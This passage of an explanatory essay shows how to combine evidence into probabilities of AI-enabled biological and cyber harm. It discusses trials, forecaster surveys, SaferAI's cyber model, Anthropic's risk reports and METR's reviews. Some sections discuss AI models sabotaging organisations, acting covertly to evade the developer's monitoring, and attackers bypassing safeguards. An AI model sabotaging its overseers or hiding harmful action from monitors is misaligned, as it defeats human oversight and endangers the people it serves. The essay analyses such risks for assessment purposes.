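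Next, researchers run a laboratory trial, and beginners with the chatbot do no better than beginners with only the internet. If the claim were false, a trial would probably turn out this way, say 90% of the time. If the claim were true, it could still happen, because small trials miss real effects and eight weeks in a laboratory is not a year. If that probability is 45%, the likelihood ratio is 0.5. Altogether,

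> 0.0204 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.051, which is a probability of about 5%

The order of the two results makes no difference. Taken together, they should more than double the worry and still leave the claim unlikely.

The 5 is probably too high for a chatbot released today. In early 2025 an expert-level virology score was unusual, but now every leading model gets one. If a harmless new chatbot would reach that level 80% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the final probability to 1.2%, below the starting point. The 0.5 may also be too low. The Active Site trial tested models from mid-2025, so its null result is weaker evidence about a chatbot released now, and its ratio should move towards 1.

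Later evidence may also point the other way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". Amodei was defending the company's expensive biology filters and didn't say which trials he meant. If he meant the ones in Anthropic's system cards, a reader who has already counted those shouldn't count them again.

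### Evidence that overlaps

Counting the same evidence twice is the easiest way to get a frightening number. Suppose the company announces expert-level scores on three tests, covering virology troubleshooting, written protocols and DNA design. Someone who gives each a likelihood ratio of 5 and multiplies them gets 125. With the trial included, the calculation becomes

> 0.0204 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 0.5 = 1.28, which is a probability of 56%

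A one-in-twenty worry has become more likely than not, although the two extra tests revealed very little. The mistake is to treat the tests as independent. The correct rule is

> LR(A, B, C) = LR(A) × LR(B | A) × LR(C | A, B)

where LR(B | A) is the likelihood ratio for the second result among models that have already produced the first. All three tests draw on much the same written knowledge, so a model that passes one will probably pass the others whether or not it can help a beginner. Suppose that, after passing the first test, a dangerous model passes the second 99% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time. The second test then has a ratio of only 1.1. If the third has the same ratio, the three together are worth 5 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 6.05, and the final probability is just under 6%.

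Results from older models can show how much two tests overlap. If nearly every model that passed one also passed the other, the second adds little evidence. A laboratory trial overlaps much less with written tests, because people can fail in the lab for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge.

News coverage also hides overlap between pieces of evidence. Five articles about one system card count as one piece of evidence, and so do a company's announcement and a database entry that restates it. Reassuring evidence has the same problem when several tests find no dangerous capability but the model would recognise all of them as tests by the same signs.

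### The starting probability and the range around the answer

One source for the 2% is the record of earlier models. If something has never happened in n comparable cases, its probability in the next case is 1/(n + 2) by Laplace's rule of succession. If there have been 50 major releases since ChatGPT and none opened the route, that gives 1/52, or about 2%. This estimate assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when models improve this fast. It also assumes that somebody would have noticed if an earlier model had opened the route. Other sources are a step-by-step estimate of the path to harm and a survey of forecasters, and it is sensible to try more than one.

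The starting probability must exclude any evidence used later in the calculation. For example, someone counts the same fact twice if they start at 10% because these models already beat virologists, then multiply by 5 for the same reason.

| Starting probability | After one test score and the trial | After three scores wrongly treated as independent, and the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 11% |
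| 2% | 5% | 56% |
| 20% | 38% | 94% |

A single figure also doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. Suppose the starting probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%, the ratio for the test score from 2 to 10, and the ratio for the trial from 0.3 to 0.8. The lowest values together give 0.3%, and the highest give 41%. Both extremes are unlikely, because three independent estimates would rarely all be wrong in the same direction. The usual way to allow for this is a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each input from its range, does the calculation, and repeats this thousands of times. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the right value and the inputs vary independently on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about 0.8% and 20%.

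The middle result is 4.4%, but the average is nearly 7% because the high results are much further from the middle than the low ones. The average is better for deciding on precautions because expected harm is proportional to the probability. If one person's general optimism or gloom influenced all three inputs, they aren't independent, and a realistic range is closer to 0.3% to 41%.

The 5% is the chance that the route is open, not the chance of a catastrophe. If an open route would add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack, a 5% chance that it is open adds 0.02 points, or one in 5,000 a year.

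### A quantitative model of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made a much more elaborate calculation of this kind for hacking. The project came from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks. For each of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states, the basic equation is

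> expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

They broke each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and stealing passwords, and assumed that an attack works only if every step succeeds. They estimated the damage without AI from crime statistics and case studies, most of which predate attackers' widespread use of AI. Then they asked how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve problems of a given difficulty. They took the problems from Cybench, a test with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a test with 40 real software flaws.

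Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. To get more estimates, Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible ones. A Monte Carlo simulation combined everything into a range of yearly damage in dollars.

The AI systems of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. A hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every problem in the tests increased it a good deal more. After the hacking results of 2026, that hypothetical AI is probably a better guide to the present than the systems described as "current". AI didn't consistently help either beginners or skilled attackers more, and no single term in the equation accounted for most of the increase.

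The seven-out-of-nine result is less impressive than it sounds, because Murray and colleagues picked only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably. They also assumed that attackers had full use of the model, either by bypassing its safeguards or by modifying an open one.

The weakest step is estimating crime from test scores. An expert had to judge, for example, how many more ransomware gangs there would be if a model could solve a puzzle that took the fastest human team a certain number of hours, and nobody has data on that. Several of the attacks begin by tricking somebody, but neither test measures deception, so the experts had to guess a model's skill in fraud from its skill with puzzles. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the problems got harder. The simulated experts predicted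 less total risk than the human experts and were more confident, so if the humans were right, the simulated experts confidently underestimated the risk.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The exercise is more useful for locating disagreements, since two people who disagree about ransomware can see whether they differ on the number of gangs or the success rate. It also makes predictions easier to check. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a forecast of ten times the damage can be checked against losses in the following years, while a forecast of "significantly" more damage is very hard to prove wrong.

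### Forecasts of an epidemic

Biology has much less crime data, so researchers have asked people for estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then did so again under various assumptions.

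| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

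The experts' answers are too inconsistent to conclude that their real estimate is now 1.5%. The world would be in far more danger if half of all non-experts could make live influenza virus than if a model had passed a written test, yet the median estimate for the test was higher. Perhaps the experts took a high test score as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in every way. Or perhaps people can't estimate such small probabilities to within a factor of two or three.

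A second survey gives another reason for caution. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, assembled after August 2025, when o3 had already passed the virology threshold. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The panels differed, and the second survey's definition of disaster also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Still, the second survey doesn't show the fivefold rise that the first panel had predicted once a model passed the threshold.

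The second panel then learned that the chatbots had not helped beginners in the Active Site trial. Among the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about two-thirds. When Parry and colleagues asked the panel to imagine a future trial in which 25% of beginners with chatbots succeeded and 5% of those without them did, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that laboratory skill matters but that lacking it is only one of several obstacles.

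The estimates for safeguards are more useful than the absolute figures because the same people made both, so a general tendency to guess too high or too low would partly cancel out when the two are compared. Protection against jailbreaks and screening of DNA orders together cut the median estimate by about two-thirds, almost to its original level.

### Which way the forecasts erred

Forecasters misjudged more than the virology threshold. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd published *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count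 the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he still predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, the research-level mathematics test, by the end of the year, and models had reached 94% by September.

Anyone who is reassured because they expect models to stay weak for several years should take this record seriously. But it doesn't justify raising every forecast of harm by the same proportion. In the Active Site trial, the forecasters erred in the opposite direction, expecting chatbots to help beginners far more than they did. The virologists did worst. Their median predictions were 30% success without chatbots and 40% with them, while the actual rates were about 7% and 5%. The superforecasters, who had been so wrong about the pace of AI, came closest, with 8% and 16%.

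Harm depends on what models can do, but also on how many people try to cause it, what other obstacles they face and how others respond. Todd's results are mainly about what models can do. After seeing the trial, Parry and colleagues' panel expected only 7% of beginners with chatbots to succeed if someone repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Given how forecasts of AI progress have gone, those figures could easily be too low, and a new trial would show whether they are.

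Forecasts of catastrophe also can't build a track record the way forecasts of test scores can, because a year without a catastrophe is almost as likely if the annual risk is 1.5% as if it is 0.3%.

### Reading a developer's statement that risk is low

Developers have more evidence than any outside forecaster, and some now publish their own risk assessments. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers models that sabotage the organisations they work in, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" in February. In April, with Mythos Preview, it rated the risk still very low but higher than before, and in August it raised the rating to "low".

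Risk labels such as "low" and "very low" have no fixed meaning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and concludes that the choice is partly a matter of feel. In June, Anthropic corrected a system card because its summary rated the risk as "low" and its main text as "very low". That was presumably a slip, but it would have been easier to spot if the ratings had been numbers, such as one in a thousand and one in a million. Aviation does better by using numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

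The reason for a change in rating matters as much as the new rating. Anthropic attributes this change to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in its hacking tests. According to thezvi, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". So Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because it trusted its own reasoning less, not because it had calculated a higher probability of disaster. That is a sensible reason, but a reader can't tell how much of the "low" rating reflects the danger and how much reflects the company's doubt.

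It also helps to look for the claim that holds up the others. In this report it is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they couldn't plan or do much harm without leaving signs that Anthropic would detect. Anthropic accepts that if this is false, many of its other claims fail too. An invented example shows how much that matters. Suppose four protections must all fail before a model can cause a catastrophe. Each fails 5% of the time if the model can't act covertly and 70% of the time if it can, and there is a 10% chance that it can. Each protection then fails 11.5% of the time overall. Someone who treated the failures as independent would calculate

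> 0.115⁴ = 0.00017, or about one in 5,700

The correct calculation keeps the two cases apart:

> 0.9 × 0.05⁴ + 0.1 × 0.70⁴ = 0.024, or about one in 42

Nearly all the danger comes from the chance that the central claim is wrong, so more evidence on that claim would help far more than a fifth protection of the same kind.

Anthropic also argues that it has considered the important ways a model could do serious damage, and lists eight. thezvi objects that a company will naturally have answers to the dangers it thought of, so its success with those eight shows little about dangers it didn't think of. I find this persuasive because the break-ins during Anthropic's own hacking tests came from a set-up mistake the company had not foreseen.

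For new biological weapons, Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives one in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high ends gives one in 500. thezvi reports overall estimates from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which matches those products if there are ten such groups. With 30 groups, the top figure would be about one in 17. thezvi asks how many groups there are and how many attempts each can make, and considers several of the ranges too low, especially the one for accidental release.

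thezvi would call the overall risk from badly behaved models "medium". The arguments turned out weaker than expected, which slightly reduced thezvi's confidence that the risk is low. Even so, thezvi praises the report, because Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures that nobody had forced it to reveal. In one, a wrongly applied "internal use" label had left some contractors' conversations without biology classifiers for almost a year. About 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges were involved.

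### What METR's reviews add

Anthropic lets METR check some of these arguments against material the public can't see. It has done so since at least 2025, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of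 it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report to go on. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

METR's October 2026 review covered the August report's section on badly behaved models. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

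A risk may be low because the model lacks the ability to cause harm or because people would stop it, but the first reason becomes less reassuring as models improve. Research automation shows how quickly that can happen. The August report stated that AI had not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, the company's threshold for concern. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company had become less confident about this because its best internal tests were barely keeping up with the models. That autumn, METR's study of Anthropic concluded that AI probably accounted for most of the near-doubling in pace. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the threshold has "already been crossed". METR's range of about 1.3 to 3 times the old pace leaves open whether it has,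 but by December the August statement had become very doubtful.

Anthropic isn't the only company with this problem. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often published strong results on dangerous tasks and then declared the model safe enough without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. He also argued that they did too little to get the best performance from their models, and shared too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered. Some developers have since become more open, but the missing step, which also troubled Murray and colleagues, is getting from a score to an amount of harm. Anthropic now concedes the general point, writing in a post quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*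 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

### Why people who share the evidence still disagree

Two people can read all of this evidence, make no mistakes, and still reach very different estimates, partly because they started with very different ones. In Parry and colleagues' first round, the middle half of the estimates for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 2.5 would raise these to about 0.0125% and 2.5%, which still differ by a factor of about 200. Raising the lower estimate to 1% would take a likelihood ratio of around 200, and no study of chatbots comes close to that. The panel's estimates moved closer together in the second round, but its members had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

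The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Their criticism is strongest for human extinction. It is weaker for a biological attack or a hacked power grid, where history and engineering constrain some of the estimates, though only loosely, as the spread of estimates in Parry and colleagues' survey shows.

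People also differ in how much weight they give to rare, very large losses. Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage each year. At 0.2%, the top of its range for new biological weapons, that would still be tens of billions. Some people focus instead on the 99.8% chance that nothing happens. I think it is reasonable to resist multiplying an enormous loss by a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand, but 0.2% is large enough to act on. People insure their homes against fire, and the chance that a given American home has a reported fire in any year is roughly 0.2%.

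The deepest disagreement is about how well society would cope. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people and institutions adapted. They argue that companies and governments adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, which leaves time to respond. They also think that most protection against misuse has to come from outside the model. A chatbot that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for fraud, but email filters, browsers and banks can still stop the fraud. On this view, a more capable chatbot needn't mean much more harm, and it is better to make society more resilient than to try to limit who has the technology.

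Those who expect catastrophe doubt there will be time to adapt. thezvi thinks that if AI automates its own development as quickly as current trends suggest, it would probably kill everyone. Defences such as email filters improved because people survived the early failures and learned from them. A society might not get a second chance if AI systems far more capable than their overseers were working against them. thezvi also sees the run of careless errors in Anthropic's report as a reason to expect more.

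The revenue figures Todd collected suggest that spending on AI is growing faster than forecasters expected. This is some evidence against slow adoption, although subscribing to a coding tool is very different from letting AI run a hospital. Hugging Face removed its intruders within days, but only after they had done serious damage.

Society may also cope better with some dangers than with others. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to give to everyone. Two people who accept every figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would still disagree by a factor of three about the risk in a world where half of non-experts can make influenza, if only one of them expected governments and companies to put the extra safeguards in place.
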